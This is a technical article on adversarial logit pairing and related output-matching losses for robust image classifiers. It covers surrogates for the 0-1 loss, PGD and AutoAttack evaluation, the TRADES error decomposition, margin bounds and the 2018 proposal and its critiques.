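# Adversarial logit pairing and output-matching losses as substitutes for the 0-1 misclassification loss

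## Adversarial inputs, logits and the 0-1 loss

Adversarial logit pairing, introduced in 2018, trains image classifiers to withstand small, deliberate changes to their inputs. It adds a penalty that grows with the distance between a classifier's logits (its outputs before they are converted to probabilities) on an image and on a tampered copy. Such penalties are called output-matching losses, and later methods use other measures of distance. The goal is fewer wrong answers, which the 0-1 loss counts directly, but the gradient of that count is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't minimize it. These methods reduce the distance instead because training can do so gradually.

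Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing that a small change to an image can switch the class a neural network assigns to it. In their own most extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made a network misclassify photographs by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change the eye cannot detect. The altered copy is called an adversarial input and the original a clean input.

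### From logits to a predicted class

A neural network classifier computes one raw score for each class. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

where z_i is the logit of class i and K is the number of classes. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, which is always the one with the largest logit.

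Suppose a classifier distinguishes two classes, cat and dog, and a picture of a cat produces a logit of 1.0 for cat and 1.5 for dog. Softmax gives cat a probability of 0.378 and dog 0.622, so the prediction is dog. The margin, which is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, is −0.5, and a negative margin always means the prediction is wrong.

Multiplying every logit by the same positive number changes the probabilities but not the predicted class. A number above 1 pushes the largest probability towards 1 and the others towards 0, while a number below 1 makes the probabilities more equal. Scaling the logits up can make an attack fail.

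### The 0-1 loss and its missing gradient

A loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is, and training lowers its average over many examples. The most direct choice is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 when the predicted class is wrong and 0 when it is right, so its average is the error rate.

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how fast the loss changes with each weight, then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In the cat example, suppose a small change to the weights raises the cat logit from 1.00 to 1.01. The margin improves from −0.50 to −0.49, but the prediction is still dog and the 0-1 loss is still 1, so the loss's rate of change is zero. The same holds at every margin except zero, where the loss jumps and has no rate of change.

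Unlike the 0-1 loss, cross-entropy, the usual training loss, falls as the logit rises, from 0.974 to 0.968 for the cat picture. It is −ln p_y, where p_y is the probability that the classifier gives the true class y. Its gradient with respect to the true class's logit is p_y − 1, here −0.622. The sign gives gradient descent a direction, and the size indicates how much the loss can still fall.

Minimising the 0-1 loss is NP-hard in general, so avoiding gradients does not make it easy. An algorithm that always minimised it quickly would also quickly solve a huge class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) proves a strong version of this for linear classifiers, which divide the inputs with a flat boundary. Even when an "and" of a few yes-or-no features labels 99% of the examples correctly,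 it is NP-hard to find a linear classifier that gets 51% of them right.

The result has limits. When a flat boundary can separate the classes perfectly, many algorithms find one efficiently, as He and Little (2023) point out in *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem*. The NP-hardness proofs also apply only to algorithms that must return a linear classifier. For algorithms that can return any kind of classifier, the case for hardness rests on cryptographic and average-case assumptions instead, according to *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015). Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) observe in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* that the adversarial version of the problem is NP-hard in general, even when the permitted change to the input is zero.

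### Surrogate losses as upper bounds

A surrogate loss is a differentiable function that training minimises in place of the 0-1 loss. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) explains that researchers choose surrogates that never fall below the 0-1 loss, so that minimising the surrogate limits the error rate. If the average surrogate loss is 0.1, the error rate cannot exceed 10%.

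Two common examples, the hinge loss max(0, 1 − m) and the logistic loss log₂(1 + exp(−m)), depend only on the margin m.

| Margin | 0-1 loss | Hinge loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| 0 (a tie, which counts as an error) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.41 |
| −2 | 1 | 3 | 3.07 |

The hinge has one corner, at a margin of 1, which causes no trouble for gradient methods in practice. With two classes, cross-entropy is the logistic loss apart from the base of the logarithm. The base affects whether the loss is an upper bound on the 0-1 loss. In natural logarithms, the misclassified cat had a cross-entropy of 0.974, slightly less than its 0-1 loss of 1. Zhang and colleagues use base 2, which makes the loss exactly 1 at a margin of zero. Changing the base only multiplies the loss by a constant, so the best weights stay the same.

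The bound holds in only one direction, so a large surrogate loss need not mean many errors. Nguyen and Sanner (2013), in *Algorithms for Direct 0–1 Loss Optimization in Binary Classification*, give an example with 300 points in two classes, a tenth of them outliers. The best linear boundary makes 39 errors, while the boundaries that minimise the hinge, logistic and squared losses each make at least 61. The bottom row of the table suggests that outliers pull these boundaries towards themselves, because a point far on the wrong side has the same 0-1 loss as a near miss but three times the surrogate loss of a tie. A separate theory, that of calibration and consistency, covers when optimising a surrogate also optimises the error.

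### What the adversary may do

A defence needs a threat model, which states the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivial to refute.

In image classification, the adversary can usually change every pixel, but none by more than a small amount ε. This limit is written ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where x is the clean input, x′ is the adversarial input, and the norm is the largest single change. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, ε is usually 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between the darkest and brightest value of a colour channel. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models that RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust classifiers, rates at this setting. Real attackers need not respect such a limit,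 and Carlini and colleagues call this threat model "highly limited". They defend it because a classifier that fails under this limit will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too.

A white-box attacker has access to the whole model, including its weights. A black-box attacker lacks the weights but may be able to send the model inputs and see its outputs. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses the same division in its taxonomy of attacks. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box testing, following the old principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret.

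Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong class. The difference is considerable on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with a thousand classes. A classifier that resists attempts to make it label a cat as a randomly chosen class, such as teapot, may still label the cat as a lynx.

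### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard white-box attack. It turns the machinery of training on the image: the weights stay fixed and the pixels move so as to raise the loss. (Despite the name it climbs, or descends on the negative of the loss.) Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use this form of it:

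1. Start from a random point within ε of the clean image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, usually cross-entropy, with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move each pixel value up or down by a fixed step size α, according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Project, which means bringing any value that has strayed further than ε from the original back to the limit. Values must also stay within the valid range for an image.
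5. Repeat from the second step a set number of times, then check which class the model predicts.

Each pass computes x_(t+1) = Π[x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x_t, y))], where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and Π for the projection. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps, using ε = 8 and α = 2 on the 0–255 scale. If a pixel value is 100 in the clean image, the random start puts it at 97 and its gradient stays positive, the first five steps take it to 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107. The sixth takes it to 109, which the projection cuts to 108, where it stays. A targeted version lowers the loss for the chosen wrong class instead of raising it for the true one.

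One run can end at a poor local maximum, so attackers often restart from several random points and count the attack as a success if any run fools the model. More steps and restarts lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' trained network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The same network was 93.2% accurate against 40 steps from one start, 91.8% against 100 steps from one start, 90.4% against 40 steps with 20 restarts, and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts.

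### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training means training on adversarial inputs generated against the current model. Mądry and colleagues write it as one problem inside another:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation δ that raises the loss most for a given image and the current weights. The outer minimisation is the defence, which adjusts the weights so that even this worst case has a low loss. PGD approximates the maximum for each batch of images, and gradient descent then updates the weights as if the perturbed images were ordinary training data. Danskin's theorem justifies that update when the function is smooth and the maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for neural networks, but in experiments the adversarial loss fell steadily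 during training, which suggests that the update still works.

Robustness depends heavily on the quality of the inner attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained with a single large gradient step at the full ε, the network overfit to that narrow set of perturbations and showed no robustness to PGD. Training against PGD itself improved robustness but lowered accuracy on clean images. Their wide CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy fell from 95.2% with ordinary training to 87.3% with adversarial training, and the adversarially trained network scored 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD.

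The loss in this scheme compares the output on the adversarial input with the true label, whereas an output-matching loss compares it with the output on the clean input.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier gets right under every allowed perturbation, and robust error is the remaining share. Nobody can check every perturbation. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and at ε = 8/255 each may take up to 17 levels, so the number of allowed versions of the image has about 3,780 digits. An attack samples a tiny part of this space. If it finds an adversarial input, anyone can confirm the mistake by running the classifier. If it finds none, one may still exist. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a better attack can lower it.

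Attacks also miss adversarial examples because, like training, they use a surrogate for the 0-1 loss. Robey and colleagues give an example with ten classes and two permitted perturbations. The first perturbation leaves the true class with a probability of 0.11 and every other class with 0.10 or less, so the prediction is still correct, but the cross-entropy is 2.21. The second gives the true class 0.49 and another class 0.51, which causes an error, but the cross-entropy is 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first and reports failure.

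Large logits can also make PGD fail. If the logits for a correctly classified image of a cat are 1,500 and 1,000 instead of 1.5 and 1.0, the probability of "cat" rounds to 1, the gradient of cross-entropy rounds to zero, and PGD has no gradient to follow. This is gradient masking, in which gradient attacks fail although adversarial inputs exist. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports the effect in a published CIFAR-10 defence, where dividing the logits by a constant made PGD far more effective.

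AutoAttack is their remedy, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each new defence:

- The first is a version of PGD on cross-entropy that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far.
- The second runs the same procedure on a different loss, built from the margin divided by a gap between logits, so that rescaling the logits has no effect. It aims in turn at nine wrong classes.
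- FAB, the third, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction.
- Square Attack uses random search and no gradients at all.

An input counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. Using different attacks matters because one that works on most models can fail completely on another. On one CIFAR-10 model, the first attack left accuracy at 89.48% and the second reduced it to zero. On another, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44%, while the best gradient-based attack reduced it only to 32.34%. Carlini and colleagues treat a gradient-free attack outperforming white-box ones as strong evidence of gradient masking.

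Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. AutoAttack was still RobustBench's standard tool in September 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Robust accuracy scores have risen since 2020 but remain well below clean accuracy. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists 43.21% for a 2020 baseline and 70.69% for a 2023 model, which *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) places fifth on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard.

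These scores are also upper bounds on robust accuracy. Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimal test, and according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), RobustBench shows a "best known accuracy" beside each AutoAttack figure. A lower bound requires a proof that no allowed perturbation can fool the model on a given set of inputs, which is much harder to obtain and often infeasible for large networks. The two bounds can be close. For one MNIST model in Croce and Hein's survey, AutoAttack left 93.96% accuracy and a proof guaranteed at least 93.32%, so the true robust accuracy on that test set lies between the two, a range of 0.64 points.

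## How a distance between two predictions stands in for an error

An output-matching loss does not include the label, so on its own it cannot measure whether a prediction is correct. It relates to the error rate because robust error can be split into two parts, one of which depends on whether an attack changes the classifier's prediction. Zhang and colleagues based their 2019 training method, TRADES, on this split.

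### Natural error and boundary error

A classifier can fail on an input in two ways. It may get the clean input wrong, or it may get the clean input right and some allowed perturbation of it wrong. The share of inputs it gets wrong when clean is the natural error, which is just the ordinary error rate. The share it gets wrong only under perturbation is the boundary error, so called because these inputs lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. No input belongs to both groups. Together they make up the whole robust error, because leaving an image unchanged is one of the allowed perturbations:

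robust error = natural error + boundary error

One TRADES network for CIFAR-10 was 84.92% accurate on clean images and 56.43% accurate against 1,000 steps of PGD. Its natural error was therefore 15.08% and its boundary error at least 28.49%, since a better attack might find more. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) points to the same imbalance in Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. Boundary error accounts for roughly 41 of that network's 54 points of robust error, which suggests that most of the room for improvement is there.

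Reducing one part of the robust error can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and the correct class alternates every ε. A classifier that follows the alternation exactly has no natural error, but every input lies within ε of a switch, so its boundary error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is lower.

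### Replacing the error with a disagreement

Natural error already has a familiar surrogate in cross-entropy. Boundary error needs one too, and the route to it starts from a simple observation: if the clean prediction is right and the adversarial one is wrong, the two predictions differ. Writing f(x) for the predicted class,

boundary error ≤ share of inputs for which some allowed x′ gives f(x′) ≠ f(x)

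The right-hand side is the average of a disagreement indicator, which is 1 if an allowed perturbation can change the predicted class and 0 otherwise, so it does not depend on the true label.

Disagreement can exceed the boundary error. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) note in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* that disagreement and error coincide when the clean prediction is correct. When it is wrong, a perturbation that moves the prediction to any other class, including the correct one, counts as a disagreement but adds nothing to the boundary error. The excess cannot exceed the natural error, so it is at most 15.08 percentage points for the TRADES network above. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) removes the excess by counting a disagreement only where the clean prediction is correct,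 but checking that condition requires the label.

Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) prove in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* that robust error is at most the disagreement term plus the usual bound on ordinary classification error. Only the second term needs labels, so unlabelled images can help reduce the first. Uesato and colleagues tested this idea on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled and 32,000 unlabelled images. Adding a matching loss on the unlabelled images raised robust accuracy by 12.9 percentage points over baselines that used only the labelled images.

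Gradient descent cannot minimize the disagreement indicator directly because, like the 0-1 loss, the indicator usually stays the same when the weights change slightly. Suppose a three-class classifier gives logits of (3, 1, 0) on a clean image and (1.9, 2.1, 0) on its adversarial copy. The prediction changes from the first class to the second, so the indicator is 1. If a small change to the weights raises the first adversarial logit to 1.91, the indicator is still 1, but the squared distance between the two sets of logits falls from 2.42 to 2.40.

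Adversarial logit pairing uses this squared distance. Uesato et al. and Wang et al. instead use the KL divergence, an asymmetric measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The matching term in TRADES comes from a bound on robust error.

### What a squared logit distance guarantees

A small enough distance between the clean logits z and the adversarial logits z′ rules out a change of class. Suppose the clean prediction is correct with margin m > 0, so the true class's logit in z exceeds every other by at least m. If the attack changes the predicted class, some wrong class's logit in z′ is at least as large as the true class's. So if the true class's logit changes by a and that wrong class's by b, then b − a ≥ m.

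For any two numbers, (b − a)² ≤ 2(a² + b²), because the right side exceeds the left by exactly (a + b)². And a² + b² cannot be more than the squared distance over all the logits. Therefore a flip requires

‖z − z′‖² ≥ m²/2

The cheapest way to reach a tie is to lower the true logit by m/2, raise its nearest rival by m/2 and leave the others alone. Rearranged, the inequality gives a smooth upper bound on a 0-1 quantity:

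flip indicator ≤ 2‖z − z′‖² / m²

For example, suppose every correctly classified image has a margin of at least 2, and the largest squared distance that an allowed perturbation can cause, averaged over those images, is 0.2. The boundary error is then at most 2 × 0.2 / 4, or 10%. If the margins are only known to be at least 0.5, the same distance gives a bound of 160%, which is useless.

The bound needs the largest distance over all allowed perturbations. Training measures the distance only at the perturbed copy its attack found, and another perturbation could produce a larger one. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, cover every perturbation by using the network's Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how far the logits can move per unit of change in the input. They prove that no perturbation with a Euclidean length below m/(√2·L) can produce an error. The √2 is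 the same factor as in the inequality above, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, gives the guarantee in the same form. However, L is hard to find. For a small network with ordinary training, the limit Tsuzuku and colleagues computed was about 40 times their estimate of the true constant, so the region they could certify was correspondingly small.

### Where distance and error come apart

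The guarantee depends on the margin and on a correct clean prediction, but a squared distance alone includes neither. The first class is the correct one in each pair of logits below.

| Clean logits | Adversarial logits | Squared distance | Does the class change? | Is the adversarial prediction wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0) | (1.9, 2.1, 0) | 2.42 | Yes | Yes |
| (3, 1, 0) | (6, 1, 0) | 9 | No | No |
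| (0.3, 0.1, 0) | (0.19, 0.21, 0) | 0.0242 | Yes | Yes |
| (0.3, 0.1, 0) | (0.6, 0.1, 0) | 0.09 | No | No |
| (0, 5, 0) | (0, 5, 0) | 0 | No | Yes |

The clean logits (3, 1, 0) have a margin of 2, so changing the predicted class requires a squared distance of at least 2. The successful attack in the top row has a squared distance of 2.42. The attack in the next row moves the logits much further without changing the predicted class.

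#### The scale of the logits

Multiplying all the logits by 0.1 divides each squared distance by 100 but changes no decision. The ratio in the inequality, 2‖z − z′‖²/m², stays the same because the margin m shrinks by the same factor as the distance. For the flipped pair, the ratio is 1.21 at either scale. But a matching loss usually contains only the distance, so a network can lower the loss by shrinking all its logits without becoming more robust.

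Logits can shrink even when a defence works. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) found that adversarial training reduces both the gaps between logits and the gradients that an attacker uses to close them. (Logit squeezing, which penalises large logits directly, was introduced in the same 2018 proposal as logit pairing.) The gradients shrink far more than the gaps, so the network becomes harder to fool. A fall in logit distance is therefore hard to interpret without the margins.

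Large logits cause a different problem, gradient masking, which makes PGD fail. Earlier work had reported that networks trained without any adversarial inputs suddenly start to resist PGD if training continues long after they have fitted the data. In *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*, Van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026) traced this apparent robustness to gradient masking. They trained such networks for a million steps with cross-entropy, which keeps pushing the logits up, then repeated the attack with the logits scaled down wherever the gap between the largest and smallest exceeded 20. The apparent robustness vanished almost completely on CIFAR-10, and most of it vanished on MNIST. If PGD failed like this during training, a matching loss would compare each clean image with a copy that differs from it only by the random starting noise.

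#### Penalties for harmless changes

The squared distance between (3, 1, 0) and (6, 1, 0) is nearly four times that of the pair whose predicted class flips, yet the perturbation has only made the classifier more confident in the right answer. Adding 10 to every logit in (3, 1, 0) gives (13, 11, 10), a squared distance of 300, even though softmax gives exactly the same probabilities for both.

He, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PIAT*, call it "too demanding" to require outputs of the same absolute size on clean and adversarial inputs. They instead divide each set of logits by its length before taking the squared distance, so that only the relative sizes count. This works well on the examples above. The flipped pair now has a distance of 0.258 and the harmless pair 0.024, and multiplying all the logits by 0.1 changes neither distance. However, adding 10 to every logit still produces a distance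 of 0.40, which is larger than the flipped pair's.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, adding this term to a version of adversarial training that averages the model's weights across epochs raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.08% to 48.80%, and clean accuracy from 79.08% to 80.76%. The term also gives more weight to images on which the classifier is unsure of the true class, so the normalisation may not account for all of the improvement.

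#### Agreement on a wrong class

In the last row of the table, the classifier gives the same wrong answer on both inputs. The distance and its gradient are both zero, so changing the pairing weight (the number that multiplies the matching term) has no effect. The margin inequality does not apply because the clean margin is −5.

Matching might do harm when the clean prediction is wrong. If the prediction for a perturbed copy is closer to the right answer, the matching term pulls it towards the worse one. Dong, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022), in *The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend*, describe this as "wrong guidance". They replace the clean image in the comparison with an easier copy, made by running PGD in reverse so that each step lowers the loss for the true class. The adversarial output then has a target that is more likely to be correct.

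Their evidence that matching does harm is indirect. They sorted test images by how reliably an adversarially trained network classified them, and the half it classified less reliably lost more accuracy as the attack grew stronger. This shows that those images are fragile, which could be true whether or not matching makes them worse.

Wang and colleagues ran a more direct test and got a contrary result. They adversarially trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 until it classified 87% of its training images correctly, then retrained it with a KL matching term applied only to the 13% it had misclassified. Robustness on test images improved significantly, and by more than when they applied the term to an equal number of correctly classified images.

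The two findings can be reconciled because Wang and colleagues kept the cross-entropy loss on the adversarial copies of the misclassified images. Training therefore still pushed the outputs towards the true class, while the matching term discouraged large changes in them. Their result supports adding a matching term to a classification loss for misclassified images, but gives no reason to think that matching alone would help.

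*Robust Alignment* (2026) defines separate risks for images the classifier gets wrong, images it gets right near the decision boundary, and images it gets right further away. For the images near the boundary, the strength of the perturbation in training hardly affected final robustness, but moderate perturbations improved clean accuracy.

### Why a classification loss must accompany the distance

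A network that ignores its input and returns the same logits for every image has a matching loss and a boundary error of exactly zero, but it is wrong 90% of the time on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes. Tsuzuku and colleagues observe that constant functions also become the best solution to their training problem if the robustness demanded is extreme.

Even a classifier that responds to its input can satisfy a matching loss perfectly while getting its two classes backwards. Zhai and colleagues study a problem in which two classes form clouds of points around opposite centres in a high-dimensional space. Given enough unlabelled points, an algorithm can find the direction that separates the clouds, and a single labelled point is then enough to determine which class is on which side. With high probability, the resulting classifier has a robust error of at most 1%. Swapping its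 two answers would not change which predictions disagree, but it would make the classifier wrong at least 99% of the time.

Cross-entropy uses the correct label, so it can correct a wrong prediction even where the matching term has no gradient. For example, if the logits are (0, 5, 0) and the first class is correct, cross-entropy is 5.01. Its gradient with respect to the first logit is −0.99, so gradient descent strongly raises that logit. TRADES uses cross-entropy on the clean input as a substitute for natural error, and the matching term as a substitute for boundary error. Adversarial logit pairing adds its distance to adversarial training, which already applies cross-entropy to the adversarial input.

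Cross-entropy also penalises shrinking the logits, but a large enough pairing weight can outweigh that penalty. For the clean logits (3, 1, 0), cross-entropy is 0.17, and it rises to 0.94 if all the logits shrink to a tenth of their size. If the total loss is cross-entropy plus the pairing weight times the squared distance for the flipped pair, then with a weight of 0.1, shrinking the logits raises the total from 0.41 to 0.94. With a weight of 0.5, shrinking them lowers the total from 1.38 to 0.95, so training would favour the small logits even though the attack would still change the class.

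## The 2018 proposal of adversarial logit pairing

Harini Kannan, Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow proposed adversarial logit pairing (ALP) in March 2018. They added a squared distance between clean and adversarial logits to the adversarial training loss, and reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under a white-box attack, compared with 1.5% for the best earlier defence. Four months later, in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) reduced the accuracy of a released ImageNet model to 0.6% under the same perturbation limit. Later losses still kept ALP's structure of a classification loss plus a weighted distance between two outputs, which predated ALP by a few years.

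### Earlier matching losses

Goodfellow had co-written one of the earlier proposals. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, wanted a network to give the same answer for a photograph before and after compression, resizing or cropping. They made a copy x′ of each training image x by adding random noise to its pixels, and minimised

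L₀(x) + α · D(f(x), f(x′))

where L₀ is the usual loss for the task, f(x) is the network's output, D is a distance and α does the job of the pairing weight. The task loss applies only to the clean image. Zheng and colleagues had also tried training on noisy images directly, but the network then fitted its task badly. On an image-ranking task, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 cut its score from 7,312 to 6,300. The matching term did no such damage. It raised accuracy on heavily compressed ImageNet photographs from 61.1% to 67.9%, while accuracy on the original photographs stayed at about 78%.

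For classifiers, Zheng and colleagues say they use KL divergence as the distance, but their formula is the cross-entropy between the two predictions. This equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the clean prediction. Because entropy is lowest when a prediction is certain, minimising their formula also makes the network more confident, unless training holds the clean prediction fixed.

Random noise rarely points in the direction in which a network is most sensitive. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues had already proposed searching for that direction in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015), and developed the idea in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017). For each image, their method looks for the perturbation, up to a fixed Euclidean length, that moves the prediction furthest in KL divergence. The gradient of the divergence is zero at the clean image, where the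 two predictions coincide, so the search starts from a tiny random displacement. In their experiments, one gradient calculation from there was enough. Training then reduces the divergence while holding the clean prediction fixed.

The search uses the network's own prediction in place of a label (hence "virtual"), so the penalty works on unlabelled images. Miyato and colleagues wanted to reduce errors on ordinary test images, not defend against attackers. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled images, their method had a test error of 14.87%, compared with 18.56% for the same penalty with random perturbations.

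Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017) proposed the penalty closest in form to ALP's, in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*. They grouped photographs that show the same person or object and have the same label, then penalised the variance of the logits within each group. For a group of two images with logits z and z′, each is half the difference from the mean, so the variance is ‖z − z′‖²/4, which is ALP's distance divided by four. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) point out the similarity in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, and add that the earlier work did not consider small adversarial perturbations.

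Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen wanted to stop classifiers from relying on incidental features. In one experiment, a network learned to detect glasses from training data in which the photographs of people with glasses were of lower quality than the others. When the test photographs reversed that pattern, an ordinary network misclassified 65% of them and a network trained with the penalty misclassified 28%. The penalty raised the error from 2% to 13% on test photographs that kept the pattern.

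### One training step

ALP took its perturbed copies from PGD and applied the classification loss to those copies as well as to the clean images. Its objective is

minimise over θ: J + λ · (1/m) · Σ ‖z(x_i) − z(x′_i)‖²

where m is the number of clean images in a batch, x′_i is the adversarial copy of image x_i, z gives the logits and λ is the pairing weight. J is the average cross-entropy over all 2m images. Kannan and colleagues call this half-and-half arrangement mixed-minibatch PGD. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, by contrast, uses only the adversarial half. One step of training runs as follows:

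1. Draw m labelled images.
2. Attack each image with PGD, using the network's current weights, to obtain its adversarial copy.
3. Pass all 2m images through the network and keep their logits.
4. Compute the cross-entropy of every image against its true label, and average.
5. Compute the squared distance between the two sets of logits in each pair, average over the pairs and multiply by λ.
6. Add the two results, take the gradient with respect to the weights and update them. The adversarial copies count as fixed images in this calculation.

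On ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues used targeted attacks during training, citing earlier advice to judge ImageNet defences by such attacks. Engstrom and colleagues object that the advice was about evaluation, not training. A targeted attack does not search for the perturbation with the highest loss, so training against it no longer solves the min-max problem behind adversarial training.

In the example from the previous section, the clean logits are (3, 1, 0), the adversarial logits are (1.9, 2.1, 0), and the first class is correct. Cross-entropy is 0.17 on the clean image and 0.86 on the adversarial copy, for an average of 0.52. The squared distance between the two logit vectors is 2.42, so with λ = 0.5 the pairing term adds 1.21, for a total loss of 1.73.

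The gradient of the pairing term is −1.1 for the first adversarial logit and +1.1 for the first clean logit. Gradient descent therefore raises the true class's score on the adversarial copy, as intended, but also lowers it on the clean image, where the network was already right. Cross-entropy pushes that clean logit back up, but with a gradient of only −0.08. Virtual adversarial training avoids the downward pull because it holds the clean prediction fixed.

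The imbalance is probably milder in real training. According to *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019), the adversarial training loss is typically about ten times as large as the pairing term.

ALP also refers to a second version that applies cross-entropy only to the clean images, so adversarial copies influence the weights only through the pairing term. Engstrom and colleagues write the objective this way, and Mosbach and colleagues say the ImageNet model they attacked was trained this way. Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended the mixed version.

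### Why the authors expected pairing to help

Suppose an attack makes a network classify a picture of a cat as a dog. Adversarial training pushes the prediction back towards "cat", but its loss depends only on the altered picture and the label, not on the original picture. Kannan and colleagues argued that pairing supplies information about the original. The original's logits contain more than the winning class, since one cat may also score fairly high for lynx and another for fox. Matching all the logits of the two pictures should lead the network to rely on meaningful features, such as the position of the cat's ears, and to ignore those that an attacker can change without altering what the picture shows.

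The 2018 paper also compares ALP to distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's full outputs instead of only the correct labels. In ALP, a single network is both teacher and student, and the paper describes knowledge as passing from clean images to adversarial ones and back. The benefit of passing it back to clean images is less obvious. In the worked example, doing so makes a correct prediction less confident.

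Kannan and colleagues chose a squared distance on logits based on experiments. On MNIST, virtual adversarial training improved on the adversarially trained baseline, but ALP did better across several settings, even when they reversed the direction of the KL divergence. They suggested this might be because KL can saturate or because it doesn't change when all the logits shift by the same amount.

Saturation means that the gradient shrinks almost to nothing while the predictions still disagree. Take a two-class network with clean logits (10, 0) and adversarial logits (0, 10). It is almost certain of opposite answers. Write p for the clean probabilities and q for the adversarial ones:

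| Distance | Value | Gradient for the first adversarial logit |
|---|---|---|
| KL(q ‖ p) | 10.0 | −0.0009 |
| KL(p ‖ q), as in virtual adversarial training | 10.0 | −1.0 |
| Squared distance between logits | 200 | −20 |

Saturation is therefore severe in one direction of KL and absent here in the other, at least for the adversarial logits, so it can't fully explain why ALP did better in both cases.

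The other explanation is that the squared distance penalises shifts that don't change the predictions, such as adding 10 to every logit, while KL ignores them. Kannan and colleagues thought this penalty might be useful. Pairing centres the clean and adversarial logits on the same average value, which doesn't affect the predictions but could change how training proceeds.

*Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* gives a different account that doesn't depend on pairing. It treats ALP as partly a penalty on the size of the logits, because multiplying every logit by γ multiplies the pairing term by γ². Kannan and colleagues' own results make this account more plausible, since they also reported robustness from methods that need less computation and use penalties that never compare an image with its adversarial copy.

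### Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because every PGD step requires a full backward pass through the network. Kannan and colleagues estimate that training against a k-step attack takes about k times as long as ordinary training, and their ImageNet runs used 53 Nvidia P100 processors. Pairing adds very little computation, since adversarial training has already produced both sets of logits. Kannan and colleagues reasoned that developers would be more likely to adopt a defence that added almost no computation, so they tried two penalties that need no attack during training.

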